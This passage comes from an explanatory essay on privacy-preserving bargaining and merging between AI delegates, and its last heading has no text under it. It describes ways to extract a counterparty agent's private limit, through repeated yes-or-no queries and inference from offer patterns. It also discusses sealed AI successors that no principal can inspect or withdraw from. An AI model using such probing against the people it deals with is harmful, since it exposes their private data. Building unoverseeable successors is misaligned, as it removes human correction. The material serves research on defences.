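| Known preferences and a way to punish | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
| A broadcast channel (approximate) | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography (approximate) | n > k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a directory of public keys (approximate) | n > k + t | 2 | 3 |

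Two delegates therefore need cryptography, and even then they only approximate the mediator, because a delegate that cheats might still gain a little. How long the protocol takes depends on how much the delegates stand to gain and how small the gain from cheating has to be. This fits Cleve's finding that extra rounds shrink the advantage of quitting early but never remove it.

All these theorems assume strategies that are already an equilibrium when a real mediator is present. If Ben's delegate gains by telling the mediator 0, 0 and 10, it also gains by entering those numbers into the protocol.

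### Programs that read each other

The delegates need verifiable claims and binding promises to do better than they would with a mediator that has to believe what they tell it. Computer scientists have studied such promises as program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move.

This would help Fearon's two gunslingers, who couldn't trust each other's promises of peace. Each could submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it and shoots otherwise. Anyone who submits a different program gets shot at, so both do best to submit this one. Moshe Tennenholtz described the idea in 2004.

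A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, since one extra space in the other program's code would stop it from cooperating. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. Without the small chance of cooperating outright at each step, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

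Neither program deals with private data. Worse, a delegate that shows its code may show its principal's limit along with it.

### The theorem on conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the approach to players with private data. In their model, each player submits a device, such as a program, that inspects the other devices and then decides what to do and whom to show the player's data. The device can withhold the data but can't falsify them.

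U(t, s) is the payoff a party expects from an agreement if its true data are t and the agreement treats them as s. P(t) is the most the party could expect if all the others joined forces to punish it, sharing their data with each other but not with it.

- *Honesty*: U(t, t) ≥ U(t, s) for every false report s.
- *Individual rationality*: U(t, t) ≥ P(t), so that each party, knowing only its own data, prefers the agreement to being punished.

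Françoise Forges proved in 2013 that parties who can make conditional promises but can't verify each other's data can reach exactly the agreements that are individually rational and give each party a reason to report its data honestly. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that the honesty condition is unnecessary if parties can also disclose their data conditionally. Any feasible, individually rational outcome is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium gives a party less than its punishment would. These equilibria include every individually rational agreement that can't be changed to make one party better off without hurting another.

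The proof constructs the devices. For the fence, Ana and Ben each submit one with these instructions:

1. If the other device is the agreed one, show it this side's limit. Build the fence if the two limits cover the price, and share the surplus equally.
2. If it is any other device, show it nothing and refuse to build.

The instructions aren't circular, because each device checks what the other device is, not what it is about to do. If Ana and Ben both submit the agreed device, each learns the other's true limit and they can carry out the deal. If Ben submits anything else, he gets no fence and gains nothing. The agreement never leaves him worse off, so he has no reason to deviate, and the same is true of Ana.

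Ben would still like to claim a limit of $1,200, but the device can show only his true limit, and hiding it ends the deal. The fence that fell through when the true limits were $1,800 and $1,400 now gets built, and each side gains $100. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes that reports are unverified, because the device in this model verifies them.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a version for ordinary programs that is based on Oesterheld's idea and doesn't require identical code. It occasionally cooperates blindly, with probability ε, which lets a cheat gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, that is about 2% of the largest payoff.

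DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping an agent's strategy and private data in separate modules so that its code doesn't reveal the data. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device refused to disclose. The box resembles the sealed room in which AI delegates could bargain, and DiGiovanni and Clifton mention secure multi-party computation (MPC) as another possible way to build it.

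### A war that one proof would prevent

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the work, analyses an example in which the kind of disclosure determines whether two sides go to war. North and South dispute a territory worth 1. North offers South a share, and if South refuses, they fight. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and South wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong South therefore expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and a weak South expects 0.2.

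North doesn't know which South it faces and thinks the odds are even. It has two sensible offers:

- An offer of 0.6 satisfies either kind of South and leaves North with 0.4.
- An offer of 0.2 satisfies only a weak South. North keeps 0.8 if South is weak. If South is strong, they fight, and North expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The average is 0.5.

North offers 0.2, and if South is strong there is a war. In general, North makes the low offer whenever the probability of a strong South is below

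(0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2/3

A strong South could invite inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point. Suppose South has one vulnerable site, which could be in either of two places. If North launched a surprise attack on the right place, North would gain 0.1 and South would lose 0.15. If it attacked the wrong place, North would lose 0.2. North won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.05 on average, but it will attack once its inspectors have seen the site. A strong South that lets inspectors in gets an offer of 0.6 and then loses 0.15 to the attack, leaving it with 0.45. It does better to keep the inspectors out and fight for 0.6.

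Now suppose South can prove that its army is strong without revealing anything else. North offers 0.6, South accepts, and North still doesn't know where to attack. Once such a proof is possible, South looks weak if it stays silent, so North learns whether the army is strong either way.

The proof prevents the war, but North gets the whole benefit. It keeps 0.4 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from fighting, while South gets 0.6, the same as it would expect from fighting. To get a better deal, South needs a binding promise from North, so it could reveal everything on condition that North commits to offering 0.7 and not attacking the weak point. Each side then gets 0.1 more than it would from war. Without verification this deal would fail, because a weak South would also claim the 0.7.

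### Where zero-knowledge proofs fit

DiGiovanni and Clifton sort the possibilities by whether a party can reveal part of its private data or only all of it, and by whether it can make disclosure depend on the other side's promises. The table shows which agreements the parties can reach in each case, assuming that they can make binding conditional promises about their actions and that the agreement is feasible and individually rational.

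| | All or nothing | Part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure depends on the other side's promises | No further condition | No further condition |
| Disclosure does not depend on them | Either everyone reveals everything anyway, or honesty pays | Either everyone reveals everything anyway, or honesty pays about whatever remains hidden |

A zero-knowledge proof belongs in the right-hand column because it can establish South's strength without revealing its weak point. Used alone, it belongs in the bottom row because whoever receives the proof isn't bound to do anything in return. The proof alone is enough to keep the peace between North and South. Nobody has to be honest about the weak point, because the offer of 0.6 doesn't depend on where it is.

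It is not always enough. Suppose two firms compete for a contract by spending money on lobbying, which neither gets back. Each privately knows what the contract is worth to it, a value between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and each spends half the square of that value. A firm that values the contract at 0.8 spends 0.32, wins 80% of the time, and gains 0.32 on average.

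They could agree instead that the firm with the lower valuation spends nothing and the other spends a token amount. The same firm would then gain almost 0.64 on average. But the firm with the lower valuation would get nothing, so it would rather exaggerate its valuation, and neither firm wants to prove its valuation first. Each needs to release its proof only in exchange for the other's proof and promise, which puts the arrangement in the top row. An MPC protocol could check both proofs and announce only which firm should stand aside, so the firms could verify each other's valuations without seeing them.

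### Preferences leave no records

The theorem assumes that all relevant information can be verified. An army can parade its tanks and a bank can sign a statement, but nobody can certify how much Ben dislikes waiting until summer.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that Ben's delegate calculated its scores correctly from the instructions it received, and a trusted execution environment can show that the delegate runs an honest program. Neither can show that Ben's instructions were honest. If he falsely tells his delegate that only plan C will do, it will correctly follow his instructions and report scores of 0, 0 and 10.

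Even money is harder to verify than it looks, because bargainers usually want to prove that they can't pay more than a certain amount. South can offer evidence that it is strong, but Ben needs to prove a limit. A bank statement proves that he has at least $1,400, but not that he has no other account or that his sister won't lend him the rest. His limit also depends on how much the fence is worth to him, which bank records can't establish.

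Ben's past behaviour, such as paying a builder extra for a quick job, is only partial evidence, because he can choose which episodes to prove. The private data that secure computation protects best, such as tastes and impatience, are also the hardest to check.

Advanced AI systems might be easier to inspect than people if they had explicit preferences that another system could read. Clifton doubts that this would always work. An AI's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that the only way to measure it would be to run computationally intensive simulations of what the AI would do. It might also be hard to confirm that the data the AI disclosed were its actual private data.

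### Who makes the promise binding

Cryptography can prove that someone broke a promise, but it can't make them keep it. Dodis and colleagues point out that a player caught cheating during the protocol can still make whatever move benefits them most afterwards.

Some agreements need little enforcement. When South has proved its strength and accepted 0.6, North keeps 0.4 and would expect only 0.2 from a war, and South would gain nothing from one either. Peace therefore lasts as long as the balance of power does. The deal that gives South 0.7 is more fragile. Once North has seen the evidence, it would like to go back to offering 0.6 and to attack the weak point. It can't forget where that is, so it has to keep its promise for as long as the site remains vulnerable.

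Promises about money are easier to enforce than promises about armies. Ana and Ben could each pay a deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases funds automatically when set conditions are met. The contract could pay the builder and return the remainder. It could not stop Ben from telling a prospective buyer why Ana is in a hurry, though it might take his deposit if someone proved that he did.

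DiGiovanni and Clifton call their theorem an idealised standard and say that today's institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and commitment it requires. Neural networks make the problem harder because their commitments may be implicit in billions of parameters. Two networks trained by different companies might not be able to interpret each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that having to reveal strategies or source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible systems. A small, separate program that both sides can read, and that controls the delegate's payments and signatures, would be easier to hold to a commitment than the whole model.

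### Promises that clash

Even with perfect verification and enforcement, one cause of failure would remain. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two AI assistants choosing among three possible times for a meeting. Their principals meet only if both assistants choose the same time. In each pair of payoffs, the first principal's is listed first.

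| Time both choose | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3, 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1, 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1, 1 |
| No agreement | 0, 0 |

Two assistants can keep their promises and still fail to schedule a meeting, even when nothing is private. Suppose each submits a binding program that can read the other's, and each expects the other's program to insist on its own favourite slot unless it faces a program that never yields. The best reply is then a program that never yields. If both assistants submit one, one commits to slot 1 and the other to slot 2, and the meeting doesn't happen.

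More disclosure wouldn't have helped, because each had to commit before it knew what the other would commit to. Clifton warns that a greater ability to make promises could even increase conflict, because it would raise the risk of clashes like this one and could encourage parties to commit to carrying out threats. Partial improvements might therefore make matters worse, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would remove the other causes of conflict. An AI that stopped to build a more transparent successor might also fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

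One remedy, from DiGiovanni and colleagues, is to add a renegotiation step to each program. The program first computes what would happen if both sides stuck to their original demands. If the demands clash and both programs name the same better outcome, they switch to it. Here both could name slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what the players believe, being willing to renegotiate doesn't weaken an assistant's position. The main assumption is that nobody treats a program worse merely because it can renegotiate. Each player is then always willing to renegotiate at least to the point where each gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient agreement. In the example, the efficient agreements are slots 1 and 2, and the lowest payoff either side gets from them is 1, which is what each gets from slot 3.

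Renegotiation can guarantee only that the assistants avoid the worst result. They may still end up in slot 3 when slot 1 or 2 would have given one principal a payoff of 3 without leaving the other worse off.

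## What agreements and bargaining behaviour still reveal

Secure computation hides the delegates' inputs, but not what the result implies about them. Ana's delegate scored starting dates A, B and C at 7, 5 and 1. When B won, its total had to be at least as high as the others', so her delegate could infer that Ben values B at least 2 points more than A and at most 4 points less than C. Ben's delegate could have submitted 1,331 different lists of whole-number scores from 0 to 10, and only 475 of them fit both conditions.

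Ben's delegate can work out in the same way that Ana prefers next month to the summer by at least 2 points. It doesn't learn why, but it now has a hint that she is in a hurry, which her delegate was trying to hide.

The rule for sharing the cost of the fence reveals far more. Ana's limit is $2,000 and she pays $1,800 under the rule, so she gains $200. The rule splits the surplus equally, so Ben also gains $200. The surplus is therefore $400, and Ben's limit must be $1,400. Even a flawless protocol would keep his limit secret only until they agreed, when Ana could calculate it to the dollar.

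An honest mediator who announced the same result would reveal just as much. Canetti and colleagues point out that an outcome can also expose the rule that produced it. In one family of rules that weigh people's interests unequally, anyone who knows the reports and a single outcome can work out all the weights.

Rules that reward honesty make the outcome more informative. If Ben's delegate misreports what he is willing to pay, Ana's delegate can infer only the false figure from the result. *Neural Auctions Compromise Bidder Information* (2023) describes how someone could infer what bidders were willing to pay from the published results of auctions run by neural networks. Any auction that encourages truthful bids carries some of this risk, because its results depend on the bidders' real valuations.

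### Seven questions

One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a series of them can reveal much more. Suppose Ben's limit is a multiple of $10 between $1,010 and $2,000, so there are 100 possible values. A secure protocol reveals to the delegates only whether there is a deal at a given price. Ana's delegate runs it repeatedly, each time choosing a price that splits the remaining values roughly in half, much as the Danish servers searched for the market price of sugar-beet contracts.

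| Price to Ben | Is there a deal? | Values left |
|---|---|---|
| $1,510 | No | 50 |
| $1,260 | Yes | 25 |
| $1,390 | Yes | 12 |
| $1,450 | No | 6 |
| $1,420 | No | 3 |
| $1,400 | Yes | 2 |
| $1,410 | No | 1 |

After seven questions, the only value left is $1,400. Doubling the number of possible values would add just one more question.

A cap on the number of questions helps, but it has to be strict, since three answers are enough to narrow 100 possible values to 13 or fewer. Ana's delegate might also get around the cap by coming back under another name. Ben's delegate can't solve this by refusing awkward questions, because if it refuses only when the price is close to his limit, Ana's delegate can infer from a refusal that the price is close.

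Making every question a binding offer would help. Ana's delegate would then have had to accept the deal at $1,260, knowing only that Ben's limit was between $1,260 and $1,500. But the delegate could still start at $2,000 and come down by $10 at a time, and the first "yes" would come at $1,400. Ben therefore needs both binding offers and a limit on how many Ana's delegate can make.

### Less precise results

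The delegates could also agree to compute something less precise. Eilat, Eliaz and Mu (2021), in *Bayesian privacy*, studied a seller who offers different qualities of a product at different prices, so that each customer's choice reveals how much they care about quality. They measure the loss of privacy by how far the choice shifts the seller's beliefs:

loss = Σ q(t) · log(q(t) / p(t))

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the seller assigns to type t before and after the choice. If the seller learns only which quarter of the population a customer belongs to, every type in that quarter becomes four times as likely, and the loss is log 4, or about 1.39.

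If a regulator caps this loss, the seller's most profitable menu sorts customers into a limited number of intervals and reveals only which interval each belongs to. With a cap of log 4, each item must attract at least a quarter of the customers, so the regulator can check compliance by counting sales. If costs are quadratic and there are fewer customers at each higher level of interest in quality, buyers do best when the seller learns nothing, but the combined benefit to buyers and seller is then at its lowest.

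For the fence, the protocol could round Ben's limit down to the nearest $250, which gives $1,250. He and Ana would still build, and her delegate could infer only that his limit was between $1,250 and $1,500. But if Ana's limit had been $1,700, the total after rounding would have been $2,950, and they would not have built the fence even though they were willing to pay $3,100 between them.

### Payments by lottery

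Many governments publish the winner and price of each public contract. In *Privacy Preserving Auctions*, Eilat, Eliaz and Mu (2023) asked which auction reveals least about the winner's valuation, the most they would have been willing to pay, when this information is published. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, and an observer who understands the bidders' strategy can work out the winner's exact valuation. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, which shows only that the winner's valuation was at least that high. With two bidders whose valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, the second-price auction's price reveals about 0.44 bits on average, where one bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

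Randomizing the payment can reduce this loss of privacy further. The winner pays either nothing or a large fixed sum, with the odds set so that the average payment is correct. An observer learns less when the sum is larger, and the designer can bring the loss as close to zero as they like.

Ana's and Ben's delegates could use the same idea. The protocol would secretly calculate the split of $1,800 and $1,200, then pick one neighbour to pay the whole $3,000, with a 60% chance of picking Ana and a 40% chance of picking Ben. Both would see who paid but not the odds. On average each would pay the same as before, but Ana might have to pay $3,000 for a fence worth $2,000 to her. Eilat and colleagues show that if winners must never pay more than their valuation, random payments no longer help, and under mild conditions the ordinary second-price auction is the most private choice.

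### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the best-known standard for this kind of randomness in 2006. A randomised rule M is ε-differentially private if, for every outcome x and any two sets of private data t and t′ that differ in one person's entry,

P[M(t) = x] ≤ e^ε · P[M(t′) = x]

When ε is small, the outcome is almost equally likely whatever that person's data are, so nobody can learn much about them from it.

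Suppose Ben's delegate answers each yes-or-no question truthfully three times in four and falsely otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely when the true answer is yes, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. The values of ε add up across answers, so the total for seven questions is 7.7, and a series of answers can be up to 2,187 times as likely under one limit as under another. To bring ε down to 0.1 per question, the delegate could tell the truth 52.5% of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

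Differential privacy works well for statistics about thousands of people, where one person's answer hardly affects the total, but it suits two bargainers badly. If ε is 0.1, Ben can't raise the chance of any outcome by more than about 10.5% by changing his report. This gives him little reason to lie, as Eilat and colleagues note, but also little say in whether the fence goes up.

Even the choice of ε can reveal information. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011) suggests that people value privacy more when they have something to hide. If Ana's delegate insists on unusually strong protection, Ben's delegate may suspect she has something to hide. Using the same setting for everyone avoids this.

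### What haggling gives away

If the delegates haggle in the open, every offer reveals something, and so does the final deal. Auctioneers who don't use cryptography have a similar problem. In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the auctioneer sees every bid, but the losers learn only that they lost. In a descending auction, the price falls until someone takes the item, so the auctioneer never sees the losing bids, but the losers learn the winning one. *Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2025) proves that this trade-off holds for a broad class of rules when the auctioneer simply talks to each bidder and uses no randomness. For every bidder, either the auctioneer learns something unnecessary about that bidder or the bidder learns something unnecessary about their rivals.

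Some formats still reveal more than they need to. A sealed-bid second-price auction shows the auctioneer the most the winner was willing to pay. Bidders learn the same from an ascending auction, but it stops when the runner-up drops out, so the auctioneer never finds out how high the winner would have gone.

Delegates can use all three technologies and still leak information this way. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes agents that run on their users' devices. Before the talks, a secure computation checks whether the buyer's and seller's price ranges overlap. Each offer comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it lies within the sender's private range, and trusted execution environments show that both sides are running approved code. On a fast device, the overlap check takes 120 milliseconds, each proof takes 80 and the code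 check takes 45. In tests on insurance and procurement scenarios, 87% of negotiations ended in an acceptable deal.

The overlap check answers much the same question as the seven-question search, so anyone who could rerun it with different ranges could find the other side's limit. Roy and Singh acknowledge that their proofs don't hide bargaining behaviour. A quick reply suggests that the terms were acceptable, and large concessions followed by small ones suggest where the limit is. They leave this leakage out of their privacy scores and suggest random delays and concessions as future work.

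### Guessing a budget from three offers

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, by Barkha Rani, examined that problem in July 2026. In its health insurance example, the agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first. If the increases kept shrinking at that rate, the offers would level off at about $3,017, close to the true budget of $3,000.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with private limits between $2,000 and $8,000, then trained three programs to guess the limit from the offers, their timing and the number of rounds. A guess counted as correct if it was within about $300 of the true limit, or 5% of the range. Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10% of the time. The defence adds a random amount to each offer, with more randomness in the early rounds, and cuts back any offer that exceeds the limit.

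| | Ordinary offers | Randomised offers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 81.7% to 83.3% | 32.5% to 40.2% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Price as a share of the buyer's limit | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Relative length of the negotiation | 1 | 1.43 |

The higher price is a loss for the buyer, about $54 on a budget of $3,000, although Rani treats it as a slight improvement. With the strongest randomness tested, buyers paid 95.4% of their limit, and the programs still guessed correctly 26.5% of the time.

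The attack was easier than it would be in practice, because the simulated agents all followed a formula that ended exactly at the limit. But the attacking programs only observed offers, whereas a real opponent could make offers designed to test the limit. The study also proves a form of differential privacy that allows a small probability of failure. However, its formula gives an ε of 20 in the last round alone, which would allow an offer to be nearly 500 million times as likely under one limit as under another. The proof also assumes that the agent caps its offers at a public ceiling, while the experiments capped them at the private limit. The measured fall in correct guesses is therefore better evidence for the defence than the proof.

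A delegate could instead make offers on a schedule that doesn't depend on the limit until the limit forces it to stop. Ana's delegate might raise its offer by $50 every minute and stop only when the next offer would exceed her limit. If Ben's delegate accepted before then, it would learn only that she could afford the price. But if Ben's delegate knew about the schedule, it would wait for better offers, so Ana would protect her limit but pay more.

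### Delegates that say too much

A delegate built on a language model might reveal private data even if nobody attacks it. In *AgentCrypt*, Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that an ordinary mistake is enough once a model can read private data and send messages. They cite a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, leaked information in more than a quarter of cases. Better models might leak data less often, but they want a guarantee that holds however badly the model behaves. They therefore leave the protection to ordinary code, which they call a wrapper, and the model cannot override it.

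The version from May 2026 has three levels:

- *Level 1*: Agents exchange data without protection. This is suitable only for public information.
- *Level 2*: The wrapper encrypts every item an agent retrieves, so that only people with permission can read it. If an assistant confuses Aron with Aaron and sends the wrong salary to Aron's manager, the manager can't decrypt it.
- *Level 3*: Agents can also compute with private data. By default, only someone with permission to see every item the agent used can read the result.

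The default rule at level 3 prevents a kind of indirect leak. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She may see either number, but which one she gets would reveal something about Charlie's pay. Because the answer depends on Charlie's salary, the wrapper encrypts it so that Alice can't decrypt it.

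Karthikeyan and colleagues report that the system preserved privacy in all 914 test scenarios and that the agents completed 84% of the tasks correctly. The total appears to count one set of 144 scenarios four times, once for each type of ordinary mistake. In the other 338, which include attacks and mix-ups between people, the agents completed only about 63% of the tasks correctly. They failed all 12 scenarios based on real-world data leaks, and succeeded in only 10% of the 34 in which they had to keep private details out of conversations such as scheduling and negotiation. The wrapper kept the details private even when the agents failed, but agents can't settle a negotiation if nobody can read their messages.

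The system also depends on someone labelling the private data beforehand. Ana could label the date of her house sale so that only she can read anything based on it. But her delegate uses the date to decide what to offer, so Ben's delegate couldn't read the offers. AgentCrypt allows exceptions for approved calculations, such as an average over many companies, and Ana could approve the calculation that picks the winning plan. Ben's delegate would then learn whatever the winning plan implies. Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding differential privacy.

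A simpler precaution is to tell the delegate less. If the house sale matters only because it affects Ana's scores for the three plans, she can work out the scores herself and never mention the sale.

### Actions that anyone can watch

When the builders arrive next month, the whole street will know which plan won. That reveals information once, but a joint policy that runs for years does so each time the delegates act on it. Suppose Ana and Ben share a gardener, who works each Saturday for whichever of them needs more help. Every week the delegates enter scores from 0 to 10 into a secure protocol, which reveals only where the gardener should go. Ana's delegate knows its own score, so it learns each week whether Ben's was higher or lower. If Ben's score stays the same while Ana's varies evenly across the scale, after 19 Saturdays her delegate will, on average, have narrowed his score to a range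 about one point wide. Better encryption wouldn't prevent this, because Ana can still see where the gardener goes.

Outsiders can also learn from a deal. Gao and Tang note that after a company wins a contract, it has to bargain with suppliers, who would like to know how much it can afford to pay. In repeated auctions, the auctioneer can use what it learned from one sale to set the minimum price for the next.

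The parties can make their actions less revealing, but only by acting less efficiently. Ana and Ben could have the gardener alternate between them, although some Saturdays would go to the person who needed less help. South could prove its army was strong without revealing which of two places contained its vulnerable site, but if it then sends all its guards to one of them, North can see where the site is. To keep the secret, South has to guard both places, which takes twice as many soldiers.

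## Whether partial merging becomes possible while full merging stays blocked

Ana's and Ben's delegates have agreed on a fence and a gardener while keeping their own data and working for their own principals. They could combine far more. In full merging, a single successor would take over everything from both delegates and pursue a weighted sum of their goals. A sealed successor would run under protection that prevents anyone outside from reading what it holds. Nobody has built one, so arguments about it are extrapolations from much smaller systems.

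### Five degrees of integration

| Arrangement | What goes in | What stays private | Suitable technology | Rough cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hidden comparison | One number from each side | The numbers, apart from which is larger | MPC | Kilobytes of data, under a second | Repeated questions reveal the numbers |
| One-off joint allocation | A score for each option | The scores, apart from what the result implies | MPC | Seconds for 1,000 options | False scores |
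| Standing joint policy for one domain | Preferences, and regular reports on the situation | The preferences, until enough actions reveal them | MPC for dozens of situations, a TEE for more | Minutes to hours of planning under MPC | Slow leakage through visible actions |
| Shared sealed mediator | Anything relevant, in ordinary language | Whatever the mediator's answer leaves out | TEE | A few percent of speed | A broken chip or a manipulated model |
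| Sealed successor | All data, values, resources and decisions | Everything except its actions, even from the principals | TEE, for now | A few percent of speed in a TEE, or hundreds to tens of thousands of times slower with cryptography | One fault affects everything, and nobody can withdraw |

Any of these arrangements can use zero-knowledge proofs to check claims before accepting them as inputs. All except the sealed successor are partial merging, because the delegates keep some of their powers and can refuse the next deal.

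The boundary between partial and full merging can be unclear. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a formal example of two agents that each choose 0 or 1 to maximise the same utility function, and suggests viewing them as a single agent that chooses both numbers. Ana's and Ben's delegates don't become one agent by sharing a gardener, since each still works for its own principal in everything else. But if they kept adding subjects until one joint policy covered everything, they would in effect have merged fully. To keep a merger partial, they need a fixed list of subjects and a way to withdraw.

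### A joint policy that neither side can read

Hidden comparisons and one-off allocations already work, as the Danish sugar-beet auction showed in 2008. A standing joint policy is harder because it has to cover many situations and the delegates have to consult it repeatedly.

*Oblivious Markov Decision Processes*, by Alsayegh, Fuentes and colleagues, presents a planning method for a rented robot. The customer knows the task and the robot's position. The manufacturer knows how the robot responds to each command, including how often it ends up in the wrong place. Neither wants to tell the other, so their computers use secure multiparty computation (MPC) to work out a policy, which gives the best action for every position. Each computer ends up with shares of the policy that are meaningless alone.

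When the robot has to act, its computer writes its position as a list with a 1 in the entry for that position and 0s everywhere else, then splits the list into shares. The two computers multiply this hidden list by the hidden policy to pick out one action. The manufacturer's computer sends its share of the answer to the robot's computer, so the robot learns what to do without revealing its position to the manufacturer.

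The customer could still map the whole policy by asking about positions the robot never visited. To prevent this, the computers use shares to check that the robot could have reached its new position by following the policy from the last one. The manufacturer can also limit the number of questions. Alsayegh and colleagues suggest a limit of 1.5 times the square root of the number of positions, which allows four questions on a nine-square grid.

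Planning for nine squares took 4.4 minutes on two very small computers. In simulations on a desktop machine, planning for about 30 squares took hours. The work grows on average with the cube of the number of squares, so doubling that number makes planning take about eight times as long. A shortcut that assumed the value of a square changed evenly across the grid allowed planning for up to 240 squares in less than half an hour, but the estimated values were less accurate.

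These times are only a rough guide for two rivals. Alsayegh and colleagues use Shamir's secret sharing, which normally needs three servers to multiply hidden numbers. Ana and Ben are only two parties, so they would have to add a server or use a different protocol. Their gardening policy would at least be small enough, covering 24 situations if it depended on four seasons, three kinds of weather and whose turn it was last.

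Protocols designed for one kind of problem can also be faster than general ones. *Privacy-Preserving Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs* (2018) presents a planning method for several agents that each hold private information and see only part of the situation. The method encrypts their messages and disguises the contents with random numbers and shuffling, because a general secure protocol would be impractical over the many trials involved.

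### Why delegates might want more than a limited deal

Under DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem, separate delegates could use binding promises and conditional disclosure to reach any outcome that a merged successor could bring about, as long as each delegate prefers that outcome to being punished. But the theorem assumes that the promises hold.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the US and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because winning would multiply those 100 units by 100 and losing would divide them by 100. Splitting the resources equally would give each country about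 5,000 units, which even a country with a 92% chance of winning would accept.

A country that later became sure of winning would have good reason to break the agreement, though, and no higher authority could stop it. Forethought regards enforcement as an unsolved problem, but suggests remedies such as making the two countries grow in step or using AI systems that enforce the terms even against whoever built them. The countries could also make a more modest deal that covers only certain resources or expires on a set date.

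Full merging would solve this problem differently, because once both sides have handed over everything, neither can break the agreement. This is a stronger reason to merge than saving time on haggling, and it has nothing to do with privacy.

### The case that full merging stays blocked

A successor's thinking would constantly draw on the data that the delegates put in, so all of it would need protection for as long as the successor existed, whereas two delegates comparing prices only have to protect a brief calculation. At the slowdown Zhu and colleagues measured for small encrypted models, a plan that normally takes a minute would take three weeks. The successor could do some of its thinking unprotected, but the questions it passed to the unprotected part could reveal its secrets. For now, this rules out a successor that relies on cryptography alone, but not one that runs in a TEE.

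A successor that maximises a weighted sum also needs each side's preferences as a formula that can score any outcome. Ana's delegate can score three starting dates, but the successor would face choices that nobody had listed. A delegate built on a neural network has no such formula. In one online discussion of merging, a participant suggested finding the parts of each network that encode its values and maximising a weighted average of their outputs. Even if those parts could be separated, their scores for unfamiliar outcomes might be very wrong, and a successor searching for the highest total would tend to find outcomes that one network had overrated.

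The successor could instead contain both delegates intact and give them joint control of the resources. Nobody would have to extract their values, but the delegates would still be bargaining and could fail to agree.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studied how much communication agents need to reach agreement. Two agents with different beliefs try to agree on how well a task will turn out. They take turns sending messages, and each message lets the receiver rule out some possible states of the world. Nayebi proves that they can agree after a number of messages that grows in proportion to

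D + 1/(ε²δ²)

Here D is the number of possible states, ε is how close the agents' estimates must be, and δ is the chance that they fail. A task that depends on 60 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion billion states. If each state took one message, two agents exchanging a million messages a second would need over 36,000 years. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which shows that even better protocols would need a huge number of messages if the number of tasks or agents were huge.

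Agents that start with the same beliefs can agree much more easily. Nayebi cites Aaronson's result that they need only about 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of states. For estimates within ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.1, that is around 1,000 messages. Two delegates built on the same model might come close to this. Real preferences also follow patterns that are absent from the worst case, and a successor could keep both sets of beliefs instead of reconciling them. Nayebi's result is therefore evidence that two very different AIs would struggle to agree on everything, but it is weaker evidence that they couldn't merge.

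Before merging, each delegate would also want to know what it was merging with. Clifton's concern is that some facts about a complex agent could be revealed only by simulations that take a lot of computation, and this matters more for a merger than for a fence. Suppose Ben's delegate agreed to be tested in 10,000 simulated situations of 200 seconds each. One machine would need 23 days without protection, or 47 years at the slowdown measured for MPC with a dealer, although many machines could share the work. If the delegate did something dangerous in one situation in a million, the test would still have a 99% chance of missing it. Ana can accept that risk when sharing a gardener because she can end the arrangement, but she couldn't undo a merger.

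Full merging also requires that neither side keep anything back, such as a hidden bank account or a spare copy on another machine, which is very hard to prove. In a limited deal, each side only has to prove that it has put in what it promised.

The value at stake is another obstacle to full merging. Stephenson and colleagues estimated that three TEEs run by different companies could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. Delegates can keep each limited deal below that value and use different machines for different deals. A successor acting for two large companies or two governments could easily have more than that at stake, and someone who broke its hardware might gain control of its resources as well as its data.

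### The case that full merging becomes possible

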